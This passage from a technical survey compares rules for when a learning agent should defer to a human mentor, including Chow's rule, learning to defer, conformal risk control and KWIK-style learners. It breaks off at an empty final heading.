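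The evidential network's first place is a weak answer to the proofs against it. The task measures how well a method ranks its own regrets, regardless of their size, and this network's regrets were very large. Its score before rescaling was 0.81, the worst of the fourteen methods, compared with 0.11 for SWAG. Underconfidence would explain both the large regrets and the good ranking. If two images are clearly cats and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.4 on one and 0.6 on the other, its regrets are 0.92 and 0.51 nats, and its confidence alone ranks them correctly. Its aleatoric estimate did as well at the task as its epistemic one, and the two correlated at 0.999. On DCIC, it came first on seven of eight datasets when the networks trained on one label per image, but on none when they trained on the full distribution of votes.

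DCIC and APPA-REAL also have repeated labels for the training images, so Paplhám and colleagues could choose training examples by the learner's true regret, which is unknown in practice. On DCIC, this did little better than choosing at random, and with one label per image it did worse than random on six of seven datasets. Ordinary scores from the same network, such as the entropy of its prediction, beat true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons. On APPA-REAL, true regret beat random choice, but most methods did even better with their own estimates. So bad estimates do not fully explain the poor record of epistemic uncertainty in active learning, at least if epistemic uncertainty means regret.

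### Whether correlated estimates prove a failure

Paplhám and colleagues also dispute how Mucsányi and colleagues read their correlations. On CIFAR-10H, the true aleatoric part and the true regret correlate at 0.87, so a method that estimated both perfectly would have failed the earlier test. A high correlation between two estimates may reflect only the data and the predictor.

The earlier figure of 0.45 for inevitable correlation does not rule this out on ImageNet. It compares annotators' disagreement with the models' estimates of epistemic uncertainty, and if those estimates track the true regret only loosely, the correlation will be too low. The pair with a correlation of 0.15 does not help much either. Two estimates can be uncorrelated simply because one is uninformative, and the Mahalanobis detector could hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

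But the networks' overconfidence partly explains the figure of 0.87. Suppose a network gives its top class a probability of 0.99 on every image. Its regret is 0.01 nats where all the annotators chose that class, and 1.18 nats where they split 60 to 40. Overconfidence therefore concentrates regret on ambiguous images, and training on single labels encourages overconfidence. When the DCIC networks were trained on the full distribution of votes instead, the correlation fell on every dataset, for example from 0.44 to 0.15 on Treeversity#6.

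A better test is whether having two estimates helps. For an agent that wants to limit both its expected loss and its regret, the ideal score is a weighted sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic parts. Paplhám and colleagues measured how far the best weighted sum of a method's own estimates falls short of this ideal, on a scale from 0 (optimal) to 1 (random). On most of their datasets the test is uninformative, because true loss and true regret order the images so similarly that a single score is nearly optimal for both. The two orderings clearly differ on Treeversity#6 and on Pig, another DCIC dataset. The median gaps there were 0.28 and 0.40, and using both estimates instead of the better one alone shrank the gap by only 9 and 4 percent. Even these results are optimistic, because the weights were chosen using the test images and their true regrets.

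This evidence supports Mucsányi and colleagues' conclusion better than their own correlations do, but it comes from two datasets, each with one network architecture and three training runs.

### What the votes stand for

The annotators' votes are a substitute for the true probabilities. If five people in fifty call a blurred photograph of a cat a dog, the animal is still a cat, and the disagreement comes from what people can make out at that resolution and from some carelessness. Hofman and colleagues treat the annotation process as part of the world that the network has to predict and set aside the annotators' own uncertainty. This is consistent, but it means a network can have zero regret while reproducing every mistake that people make. That matters less for an agent whose mentor is one of those people, because the mentor would make the same mistakes.

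Regret in these tests reflects every cause of a bad prediction, including a network too simple for the problem or training that stopped too early, so more data would not remove all of it. The regret task also uses only familiar images, so it omits the inputs on which an agent may need its mentor most.

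## Which quantity a deference rule needs

Even an agent that knew its regret exactly would need a rule for deciding when to ask. Much of the work on such rules concerns classifiers that can decline to answer, with a fixed penalty for each declined input. But when an agent defers, it hands the input to a mentor, who also makes mistakes and may see things the agent cannot.

For a given input, let T be the agent's expected loss, A the lowest expected loss that anyone who knew the true outcome probabilities given that input could achieve, and E = T − A the regret. In practice the agent can only estimate T, A and E, and these estimates are its total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, respectively.

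### Chow's rule

The oldest rule comes from *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970). A classifier may abstain on any input for a fixed loss ε. If T is the expected loss from answering, the classifier should abstain exactly when T > ε. Under 0/1 loss, T is one minus the probability of the predicted class, so with ε = 0.2 the classifier answers only when that probability is at least 0.8. With two classes it never abstains once ε reaches 0.5, because its best guess is wrong at most half the time.

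Chow's original rule assumes the true probabilities are known, so the regret is zero and T equals A. Franc and Paplham also give a version for a Bayesian learner, which abstains when its expected loss under its averaged prediction exceeds ε. That loss includes both noise and ignorance, so in practice Chow's rule is a threshold on total uncertainty.

Chow also showed that one can calculate the error rate from the abstention rate. Suppose that lowering ε from 0.11 to 0.10 makes the classifier abstain on another 2 percent of inputs. Each of these had an error probability of about 0.1, so the error rate falls by about 0.2 percentage points. The calculation needs no labels, but both it and the rule need correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain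 errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If the predictions to which a network assigns 90 percent probability are right 90 percent of the time for bags but only 70 percent of the time for rocks, a single threshold will not suit both classes.

### The epistemic reject option

Franc and Paplham change the loss for answering to the learner's regret, with a fixed loss δ for abstaining. By the same argument, the learner should abstain when its expected regret exceeds δ. Under log loss, this rule is a threshold on mutual information.

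In the running example, the learner fits a straight line to data whose noise variance is 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)², with inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 0 the noise variance is 2.66. A learner that abstains when total variance exceeds 2 abstains on every x above about −1.1, which is 87 percent of inputs, no matter how much data it has. A learner that decides by regret instead will answer in this region once it has enough data to locate the line, and will abstain far from the data.

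Franc and Paplham also compared the rules on random cubic curves, with 3,000 repetitions. The regret rule gave the lowest regret on the answered inputs at every sample size. The total rule did almost as well with few examples, because most of the total was then regret, but it fell behind with more examples, when most of the total was noise. The test favored the regret rule, because the score was regret and the learner used exact Bayesian inference with the correct family of curves and a known noise level. The test therefore supports the rule but does not show that a neural network can estimate the regret.

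### Budgets for loss and regret

Paplhám and colleagues prove that the two rules are the ends of one family. They look for the rule that answers as many inputs as possible while keeping the average loss on the answered inputs within one budget and the average regret within another. The proof is simplest if the budgets apply to sums instead of averages. Give the loss budget a price ν₁ and the regret budget a price ν₂, where a budget that does not bind has a price of zero. Answering one more input uses T = A + E of the first budget and E of the second, so it is worthwhile when

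ν₁(A + E) + ν₂E < 1

Dividing by 2ν₁ + ν₂ makes the weights on A and E add up to one:

(1 − λ)A + λE < τ, with λ = (ν₁ + ν₂)/(2ν₁ + ν₂)

The weight λ here is unrelated to the penalty λ in evidential losses. If only the loss budget binds, λ is 1/2 and the rule is a threshold on the sum of regret and noise. If only the regret budget binds, λ is 1 and the rule is a threshold on regret. If the two budgets have equal Lagrange multipliers, λ is 2/3. The weight never falls below 1/2, because regret counts against both budgets and noise counts only against the loss budget.

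The theorem uses the true A and E, and it assumes the weighted score has a continuous distribution. This assumption can fail under 0/1 loss, because the regret is exactly zero wherever the network predicts the most likely class. Many inputs can then tie at the threshold, and the best rule may have to answer a random fraction of the tied inputs.

For deference, the more important limit is that both budgets cover only the answered inputs. A declined input lowers the number of answers by one, no matter how competent the person who receives it is.

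### The gain from asking

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaced the fixed penalty for abstaining with the loss of whoever decides next, and called this problem *learning to defer*. In its example, a model is bad at detecting a rare unpigmented form of melanoma, and its uncertainty is high in those cases. If the doctor is even worse, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

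Write M for the mentor's expected loss on the input and c for the query cost. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, state the best rule for any loss: defer when

T − M ≥ c

The left side is the gain from asking. It also equals E + (A − M), the agent's regret plus the mentor's advantage over the best possible prediction from the agent's inputs. That advantage is negative if the mentor makes avoidable mistakes. It can be positive because, as *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) notes, an expert with additional knowledge may outperform the best possible classifier.

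Both of the earlier rules are special cases. If the mentor's loss is a constant m across inputs, the agent should ask when T exceeds m + c, which is Chow's rule. Madras and colleagues prove this equivalence for the training objectives. If the mentor's loss equals A on every input, the agent should ask when E exceeds c, which is the epistemic reject option. A regret threshold is therefore right for a mentor who sees only what the agent sees and uses it optimally.

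Three invented cases show how much the rules can differ. The losses are probabilities of error, and asking the mentor a question adds a penalty of 0.1. The first case is a coin toss that nobody can predict. In the second, the agent meets an object that is new to it but familiar to the mentor. In the third, the agent has a foggy camera image and the mentor is standing next to the object.

| Case | Agent's loss T | Best achievable A | Mentor's loss M | Regret T − A | Gain T − M |
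|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Novel object | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mentor sees more | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |

If each case occurs once, the combined cost of errors and questions is:

| Rule | Cases in which the agent asks | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | None | 1.20 |
| Total above 0.35 | Coin toss, mentor sees more | 1.10 |
| Regret above 0.1 | Novel object | 1.05 |
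| Always ask | All three | 0.95 |
| Gain above 0.1 | Novel object, mentor sees more | 0.85 |

Asking every time gives a lower loss here than either uncertainty threshold, but this depends on how common each case is. With eight coin tosses for every one of the other two cases, the threshold on total uncertainty becomes the worst of the five rules, with a loss of 5.30 compared with 4.70 for never asking.

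Moving the thresholds would not produce the best rule. The coin toss has the highest total, so an agent that uses the total can't ask about the other two cases without also asking about the coin. Regret is zero for both the coin toss and the foggy image, so a threshold on regret can't separate them. No weighted sum from the theorem helps either, since each is at least as high for the coin toss as for the foggy image. The mentor's loss distinguishes the two cases, but A and E do not include it.

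The gain also determines whether to ask the mentor about a noisy gamble with high stakes. Multiplying every loss by 100 leaves the gain on the coin toss at zero. But if the mentor errs 49 percent of the time instead of 50, the same scaling raises the gain from 0.01 to 1, well above the query cost. The gain may also be large if the mentor can refuse the gamble.

Sometimes the mentor's answer determines what is correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes a method that asks the user when an instruction is ambiguous, because looking up more facts can't reveal what the user meant. This uncertainty is aleatoric given the agent's inputs, but the user can remove it with one sentence. For customer reviews, *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) similarly recommends sending inputs with high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty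 to a human, and collecting more training data for inputs with the opposite pattern. This reverses the usual rule of deferring when epistemic uncertainty is high, and it makes sense if the human has the authority to settle a disputed label.

### When asking does harm

So far a useless question has cost only its fee, but an interruption can also spoil work that was going well. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives a break-even point for this. Suppose an agent would fail with probability p, an intervention rescues a fraction r of the failing runs, and it ruins a fraction d of the successful ones. The intervention then helps on average when pr > (1 − p)d, which means when

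p > d/(r + d)

With r = 0.3 and d = 0.2, stepping in is worthwhile only if the agent is more than 40 percent likely to fail. The paper recommends estimating these rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. That is a small sample, because if 10 of 50 tasks would fail, an estimated rescue rate of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.14.

The rates also change over the course of a task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that two situations can have the same risk of failure even though a simple question would fix one and it is too late to fix the other. A threshold on risk is therefore optimal only if the benefit of intervening rises with the risk. After an irreversible step, the risk may be at its highest while the benefit of asking is close to zero, so an agent that waits for its uncertainty to peak may ask too late.

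### Learning the gain from the mentor's answers

Learning the gain does not require separating noise from ignorance. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train on examples that each contain an input, its label and the mentor's answer. Their network has one output for each class and one more for deferring. It minimises

−log p(correct class) − [mentor was right] × log p(defer)

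where the bracket is 1 if the mentor's answer matched the label and 0 otherwise. If η_k is the true probability of class k for an input and a is the probability that the mentor is right about it, the optimum is

p(k) = η_k/(1 + a) and p(defer) = a/(1 + a)

The defer output is therefore largest exactly when the mentor is more likely to be right than the agent's best guess. For class probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and a mentor who is right 90 percent of the time, the outputs are 0.32 and 0.21 for the two classes and 0.47 for deferring, so the agent defers. This is the gain rule under 0/1 loss with no penalty for querying the mentor, though the losses can include one.

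This optimum always gives the best decision, so the loss is *consistent*, meaning that training with unlimited data and a flexible enough network finds the best rule. Mozannar and Sontag note that the loss Madras and colleagues used is not consistent.

A simpler approach is to train an ordinary classifier, train a second model to predict whether the mentor will be right, and compare the two probabilities. This is also consistent, but it can go wrong when the models are too simple for the problem. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, the mentor is perfect on the larger of two groups, and the classifier can separate classes only with a straight line. A classifier trained alone on both groups fits neither, but one trained together with the deferral rule can fit the smaller group well because the rule can send the larger group to the mentor.

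Joint training is impractical if the agent is a large model that is expensive to retrain. Soen and colleagues therefore keep the model fixed and learn only when to defer. Their method was competitive with other approaches and let them change how often the model defers without retraining. They also explain that ambiguous labels are a reason to defer only if the expert handles the ambiguity better than the model does.

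All these methods need the mentor's answers, which take time or money to get. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that earlier work generally assumes unlimited access to these answers, and it limits the number of queries during training. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) considers an agent that learns while in use and always sees the outcome, but sees the mentor's answer only when it asks. If the mentor's first few answers about snowploughs are wrong, the agent may stop asking about them and never find out that the mentor is usually right. Some exploratory questions are therefore worth asking even when the estimated gain alone would not justify them.

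The paper also has the agent correct the mentor's answers instead of always adopting them, which can make even a bad mentor useful. For example, if a mentor always picks the wrong one of two options, an agent that knows this can always find the right answer by picking the other.

An experiment in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) shows how a rule based on the gain responds to the price of a question. With the experts and data held fixed, the share of inputs on which the system consulted an expert fell as the fee rose:

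| Fee per question | 0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs (percent) | 100 | 75.3 | 39.9 | 13.7 | 0 |

The final zero follows from the design, because a fee of 6.4 is at least as large as the worst loss the system could incur alone. The result at a fee of 3.2 is more informative. The average loss was 4.183 when the system never asked. When it always asked, the average was 8.898 including the highest fee, or about 2.5 without the fee. Asking therefore reduced the loss by about 1.7 on average, before the fee. A system that used only this average would have stopped asking at any fee above 1.7, but this one still asked about some inputs at 3.2 because it estimated that asking was worth the fee.

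### What the available data determine

Suppose a network gives "bag" a probability of 0.7 on each of 1,000 familiar photographs, and 700 of them show bags. Its average 0/1 loss is 0.3. As with the X-rays, one label per photograph is not enough to tell whether the photographs are all ambiguous (A is 0.3 and the regret is zero) or all clear but indistinguishable to the network (A is zero and the regret is 0.3). If a mentor labels the same photographs and gets 50 wrong, the gain from deferring is 0.25 in both cases. Knowing the split would only help us tell whether that gain comes from the network's ignorance or from something the mentor can see and the network can't.

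So on familiar inputs, single labels determine the averaged prediction and therefore the total uncertainty, at least on average over inputs that the network treats alike. In deep evidential regression, too, the total is fixed while the split is arbitrary. Single labels and the mentor's answers together determine the average gain. Paplhám and colleagues explain that ordinary labelled test data are enough to check a threshold on total uncertainty but not one on regret.

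Training labels don't guarantee that the total uncertainty or its split will be accurate on unfamiliar inputs. If a network confidently mistakes an unfamiliar rock for a plastic bag, its total uncertainty is low. A learned estimate of the gain can fail in the same way because it also extrapolates. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared learned deferral with uncertainty-based deferral on medical images with added noise or blur. Learned deferral became more sensitive to its cost settings than on clean images. Uncertainty-based deferral behaved better, with SWAG giving the best results and Monte Carlo dropout the worst. However, the Bayesian networks' uncertainty values were so small that the paper describes tuning a threshold on them as impractical.

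### What errors in the split cost

The weighted score from the theorem can also be written as

(1 − λ)T + (2λ − 1)E

If the total is correct but the agent overestimates its regret by b, and so underestimates the noise by b, the score rises by (2λ − 1)b. This increase is zero at λ = 1/2, b/2 at λ = 3/4, and b at λ = 1.

The novel object has a total of 0.3 and a regret of 0.25. If the agent estimates the regret at 0.08 and treats the rest as noise, a threshold of 0.1, equal to the fee, makes it miss a question worth 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15. If it estimates the regret on the coin toss at 0.2, it asks a needless question and wastes the 0.1 fee. A needless question never wastes more than the fee, provided that the mentor is no worse than the agent and the interruption does no harm. The loss from a missed question has no such limit, so if errors were 100 times as bad, the agent would lose 24.9 by missing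 the question but still waste only 0.1 by asking the needless one.

The known errors of ensembles would mostly lead an agent not to ask its mentor when it should. Ensembles count early ignorance as noise and miss mistakes that all their members share. Prior networks with the original loss err in the other direction, so an agent that relied on one would ask its mentor many needless questions. With a standard evidential classifier, which error occurs depends largely on the designer's choice of penalty.

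Using total uncertainty avoids errors in the split, but it doesn't make the trigger accurate. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured missed mistakes and unnecessary hedges for models that place pieces in a task shared with a human. A model that hedged whenever the entropy of its stated beliefs exceeded the median would catch 57 to 68 percent of its wrong placements, but it would also hedge on 41 to 48 percent of the correct ones. If 30 of 100 placements were wrong, it would hedge on about 50 and catch about 19 mistakes, compared with about 15 if it hedged on 50 placements at random.

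### Where each trigger is defensible

A threshold on total uncertainty is reasonable when the mentor is about equally good on every input, for example because the mentor can walk over and look. It is also the only one of these triggers an agent can learn from ordinary labelled data, without any of the mentor's answers. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) lists three situations in which this kind of trigger can fail: when the second decision-maker is a specialist who does well on only some inputs, when the labels are very noisy, and when the data have changed since training. With noisy labels, as in the coin toss example, the agent keeps asking about things that nobody can predict.

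A regret threshold handles the coin toss, but it needs a mentor who sees what the agent sees and an estimate of regret checked against repeated labels or retrained networks. Without that check, the agent may be responding to the training penalty or the random seed. If the agent has a record of the mentor's answers on similar inputs, it can estimate the gain directly and has little reason to use regret as a substitute.

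Another argument for regret is that the gain rule counts only the current decision. If the query cost rises to 0.3, it exceeds the immediate gain of 0.25 from asking about the novel object. But if the agent learns from the answer and makes no avoidable errors on the next three objects of the same kind, the total gain is 4 × 0.25 = 1. An answer about the coin or the foggy image has no such later benefit, because the agent will be just as uncertain about the next coin and the next foggy image.

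Ignorance therefore matters more to an agent that learns from the answers to its questions than the single-decision rule suggests. But as in active learning, the regret on the current input doesn't measure how much an answer will help on later inputs. For example, one answer about a mildly confusing object that the agent sees every day could prevent hundreds of errors.

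## Deference rules that do without the decomposition

An agent cannot observe its own ignorance, but it can learn to predict its errors from labelled cases that it did not train on. It makes a prediction for each case, records the loss and trains a second model to estimate that loss from the input. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) calls this second model an error predictor. An agent could ask its mentor whenever the predicted error is high.

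### Predicting the agent's own errors

Training an error predictor is ordinary regression. Each loss is one observed number, and a model that minimises squared error learns the average loss, T. The proofs about single labels do not apply because the error predictor outputs a single number rather than a distribution over probabilities.

Lahlou and colleagues want to estimate the regret, so they subtract an estimate of the noise from the predicted loss. If they can repeat an experiment on the same input, they use the variance of the outcomes as the noise estimate. Otherwise they leave the noise in and treat the predicted loss as a cautious estimate of the regret. An agent that uses the gain from asking doesn't need to estimate the noise. It can train a second error predictor on the mentor's mistakes and subtract the mentor's predicted loss from its own.

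Error prediction also detects mistakes that a whole ensemble shares. On the oscillating curve from the retraining experiments, for example, an error predictor with enough held-out data would learn the full squared error even where all the networks make the same wrong prediction.

If the agent keeps learning, its old errors can stop predicting its new ones. Its early errors on snowploughs, for example, are no guide once it has learned about snowploughs. Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the error predictor inputs that change with the training set, such as the density of training data near the case and the variance of an ensemble. Their ablations confirmed that the original input alone was not enough. They test the current model on each newly labelled case before adding that case to the training data. A deferring agent could do the same by guessing before it sees the mentor's answer, but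 it would also need to ask some questions at random. Otherwise it would learn only about errors in cases it already doubted.

For image classification, the error predictor was trained partly on classes hidden from the classifier. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual loss on images of house numbers was 0.43, a modest improvement on 0.38 for an ensemble and 0.29 for dropout. For out-of-distribution detection, the method and the ensemble tied at an AUROC of 93.3. On a task of predicting how well pairs of cancer drugs work together, the predicted errors also had the right order of magnitude, while the ensemble's were consistently too small.

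A classifier's probabilities already imply an estimate of its loss. If it gives "bag" a probability of p, the implied expected squared loss is p(1 − p). Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) prove in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* that, for two classes, an error predictor can beat this estimate only if the classifier is miscalibrated on some group of inputs that the error predictor can identify.

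Suppose the classifier gives "bag" a probability of 0.9, which implies an expected loss of 0.09, but at dusk only 60 percent of these objects are bags. The true expected loss at dusk is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which an error predictor can learn if its inputs include the time of day. But one could use the same data to correct the prediction to 0.6, and the classifier's own loss estimate of 0.24 would then be right. Error predictors are therefore most useful when nobody can retrain the model, or when they have information the model lacks, such as a doctor's notes on a patient. The theorem concerns inputs from one fixed source, so it does not limit how much training on hidden classes can help with unfamiliar inputs.

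The rover in *Explore Where It Matters* (2026) uses an error predictor to find places worth exploring. The predictor is trained on errors in the rover's model of its own motion, weighted by how much they affect the task. The same weighting would suit deference, because an agent needs help only with errors that affect its task.

### Calibrating the threshold

Any score needs a threshold, and conformal methods use labelled cases to set one that keeps the average error below a chosen limit. This works with any score, even a meaningless one, provided new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones.

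*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) covers losses that lie between 0 and some maximum B and never rise as the rule becomes more cautious. For deference, let the loss be 1 if the agent answers wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly or asks. With n calibration cases and a limit of α, the agent uses the least cautious threshold that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × (average calibration loss) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. The second term allows for the next case having the maximum loss.

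With 100 calibration cases and a limit of 5 percent, k wrong answers satisfy the condition if (k + 1)/101 ≤ 0.05, so the agent may make at most four. It sorts the cases from most to least certain and sets the threshold just before its fifth mistake. (With fewer than 19 cases even zero mistakes would be too many, and the agent would have to ask every time.)

Suppose the agent would get 20 of the 100 cases wrong. Its fifth mistake might come at position 71 with a useful score, but it comes at about position 24 on average if the scores are random numbers.

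| Score | Cases answered | Questions | Wrong answers | Error rate on answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 70 | 30 | 4 | 5.7% |
| Random numbers | 23 | 77 | 4 | 17% |

Both rules satisfy the guarantee, but the agent has to ask more than twice as many questions with the useless score. Calibration corrects the scale of a score without improving its ranking. If a change in the evidential penalty divides every epistemic estimate by eight, recalibration divides the threshold by eight too, so the agent asks the same questions as before.

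The 5 percent limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all cases, including those the mentor handled. The error rate on the cases the agent answers is harder to control because it can rise as the agent becomes more cautious. For example, if the agent answers only the case it is most confident about and gets it wrong, its error rate is 100 percent.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes two existing remedies for non-monotone losses. One replaces each case's loss with the highest loss it would have at the same or any more cautious threshold. This preserves the guarantee but can make the agent ask more than it needs to. The other applies the correction to the average loss, and its guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of cases grows. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives guarantees from stability, meaning how little the chosen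 setting changes when one calibration case is left out.

The basic guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. In the example, the true rate of wrong answers would average 4.95 percent, but it would fall between about 2 and 9 percent for nine calibration sets in ten. The guarantee also averages over inputs, so an agent could get every snowplough wrong if snowploughs were rare enough. If fog doubled the agent's error rate at every score, the rate of wrong answers would double, with no change in how often the agent asked.

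### Calibrating the weights on noise and ignorance

For continuous outcomes, conformal prediction widens a model's intervals until they contain enough of the calibration outcomes: 96 out of 100 for a target of 95 percent. Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, apply this to intervals built from two estimates:

prediction ± (γ₁ × aleatoric estimate + γ₂ × epistemic estimate)

The aleatoric estimate comes from models of the residuals, and the epistemic estimate comes from the spread of models trained on resampled data. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ rescale these estimates, so neither has to be the right size initially. For each of about 4,000 ratios γ₂/γ₁, the procedure finds the smallest γ₁ that gives enough coverage. It then selects the ratio with the lowest quantile loss, which penalises both wide intervals and missed outcomes.

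CLEAR was the best method on 15 of 17 datasets. On average, intervals from the calibrated ensemble alone were 17.5 percent wider than CLEAR's, and those from a standard aleatoric method were 28.3 percent wider. Much of the gain over the aleatoric method came from modelling the residuals, since an aleatoric baseline that also modelled them gave intervals only 3 percent wider than CLEAR's. The epistemic part mattered more where data were sparse. In simulations, the residual-based baseline covered too few outcomes far from the training data, while CLEAR stayed close to its target coverage. An agent could defer when such an interval contains values that call for different actions, such as distances on both sides of a braking limit.

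Azizi and colleagues also use the fitted weights to infer which kind of uncertainty dominates. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, the calibrated ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty was 0.03 with two features, 7.7 with all features, and about 250 with all features but a fifth of the data. The ratio moves in the right direction, but a value of 250 would mean that house prices contain almost no noise. For the run that gave 250, γ₂/γ₁ was 100, the largest value in the search.

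Calibration can check only the width of the whole interval. If the two estimates rise and fall together, as they often do, many pairs of weights give nearly the same intervals. CLEAR therefore provides good evidence for a combined trigger but little for the split. Azizi and colleagues warn that the two weights could overfit on small calibration sets (all of theirs had at least 150 cases). They also explain that, without assumptions about the data, only infinitely wide intervals can guarantee coverage at every input.

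### Asking when hypotheses disagree

A stricter kind of rule keeps every hypothesis that fits the data and answers only when they agree. In *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), an adversary chooses an input at each step, and the learner either makes a prediction or says "I don't know" and then sees the outcome. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction in the run must be within ε of the truth. There must also be a fixed bound on how often the learner says it doesn't know.

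When there are finitely many hypotheses and no noise, the learner asks whenever the remaining hypotheses disagree. Each answer rules out at least one, so a learner with N hypotheses asks at most N − 1 questions. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. With ten patrons, there are 90 hypotheses about who these two are, so the learner needs at most 89 questions to predict whether any of the 1,024 possible groups will fight.

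With noisy outcomes, the learner must ask about the same thing repeatedly. To estimate a coin's bias to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, it needs at most

(1/(2ε²)) × ln(2/δ) = 50 × ln 40 ≈ 185 flips

It then stops asking, even though each flip is as unpredictable as before. People wanted this behaviour from epistemic estimates, and here counting observations alone produces it.

A learner that must never be wrong can need very many questions. Suppose the rule has the form "yes if all of these features are present" and there are 40 candidate features. A learner that can guess makes at most 41 mistakes, while one that cannot guess may need on the order of 2²⁰ questions (about a million).

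The accuracy guarantee also requires the true function to be among the hypotheses. If it is not, the learner still stops asking, but its answers may be wrong. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) calls this requirement a major limitation of the standard KWIK ("knows what it knows") framework.

### Asking when the worst case is bad

Cohen and Hutter's agent selects its most probable world-models until their combined probability reaches β, such as 95 percent, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case reward among them. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it samples one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities and calculates the reward the mentor would get. It asks the mentor when this reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random positive margin, or when its own worst-case reward is zero. This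 resembles a rule based on the gain from asking, but with a pessimistic estimate of the agent's own performance.

They also prove a safety theorem about events that have never happened, provided a program with limited time and memory could recognise them. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause such an event is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior probability of a world-model that matches the real world until the event happens and gives zero reward forever after. Observations before the event can't rule this model out, so it stays in the set if β is high enough, and any plan that causes the event then has a worst case of zero. The designers don't have to describe the event to the agent.

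The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is one in a million, a 99 percent guarantee requires β to be within 0.00000001 of 1. The agent must then plan around models to which it assigns very low probability, and it will probably ask for help for a long time. The theorem that it eventually stops asking gives no rate. All these results assume that the real world and the mentor's policy are among the agent's models.

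In their 2024 work on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues use distances between inputs in place of Bayesian beliefs. They assume that copying the mentor's action from a similar input raises the chance of catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs. The agent weights a known set of policies, lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers, and draws a policy according to the weights. It asks the mentor at random with a fixed probability, and also whenever the mentor has never chosen the proposed action on a sufficiently similar input.

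In a run of T steps with n-dimensional inputs, the agent's extra chance of catastrophe over the whole run shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), while the number of questions it asks grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, a million steps require 100,000 questions in one dimension and about 720,000 in ten. The guarantee that questions become rare is therefore of little practical use when inputs have many dimensions.

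The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues proves that any algorithm with this kind of guarantee against catastrophe also earns high reward when some actions are irreversible. The bound on the agent's average shortfall relative to the mentor again shrinks slowly. In ten dimensions, it falls as T^(−1/22), so a million steps cut it only roughly in half.

Neural networks can only approximate these rules. Nobody can list all the weight settings that fit a dataset, so an ensemble includes only a few of them, and its members may share a mistake. The worst prediction from a five-member ensemble may be much better than the worst plausible one. Distance is easier to compute, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that an OOD detector's score could be used as the distance. But a network's encoder can map unfamiliar images onto familiar ones, as happened with posterior networks, and the agent would then fail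 to ask for help. The theorems support using disagreement, worst cases and distance as triggers, but their guarantees do not carry over to the networks.

### Combining triggers

Total uncertainty misses unfamiliar objects that a network confidently mistakes for familiar ones, and out-of-distribution (OOD) scores miss familiar cases that the agent gets wrong. An agent can cover both by deferring when either score is high, but it will then also defer on the false alarms from both.

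The earlier detector catches 95 percent of OOD inputs and raises false alarms on 5 percent of the others. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are OOD, and a threshold on total uncertainty already makes the agent ask about 60 of these and about 10 percent of ordinary inputs. If the two triggers are independent, adding the detector catches 38 more OOD inputs and adds about 4,500 questions about ordinary ones, or about 119 extra questions in total for each extra OOD input caught. With a fee of 0.1 per question, the detector is worth adding only if each extra catch prevents a loss of at least 12 on average, which may be true when mistakes are catastrophic but not when they are minor.

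Li and colleagues derive a bound on this cost for their noise-free learners. Their union algorithm runs k learners and asks if any of them doesn't know or if any two disagree. The number of questions is at most the sum of the learners' separate bounds plus k − 1, because each disagreement eliminates at least one learner. (The formula in the paper subtracts k − 1, but the proof adds it.)

Two thresholds are also harder to calibrate than one. A simple remedy is to rank each score against a separate reference set and use the higher rank, so that a single threshold controls both triggers and the calibration procedure above applies. Another option is to train an error predictor to weight the two scores, much as Lahlou and colleagues do with density and variance. This should reduce the number of questions when the scores overlap, but it requires held-out errors on inputs that are at least somewhat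 unfamiliar.

### Testing a deference rule

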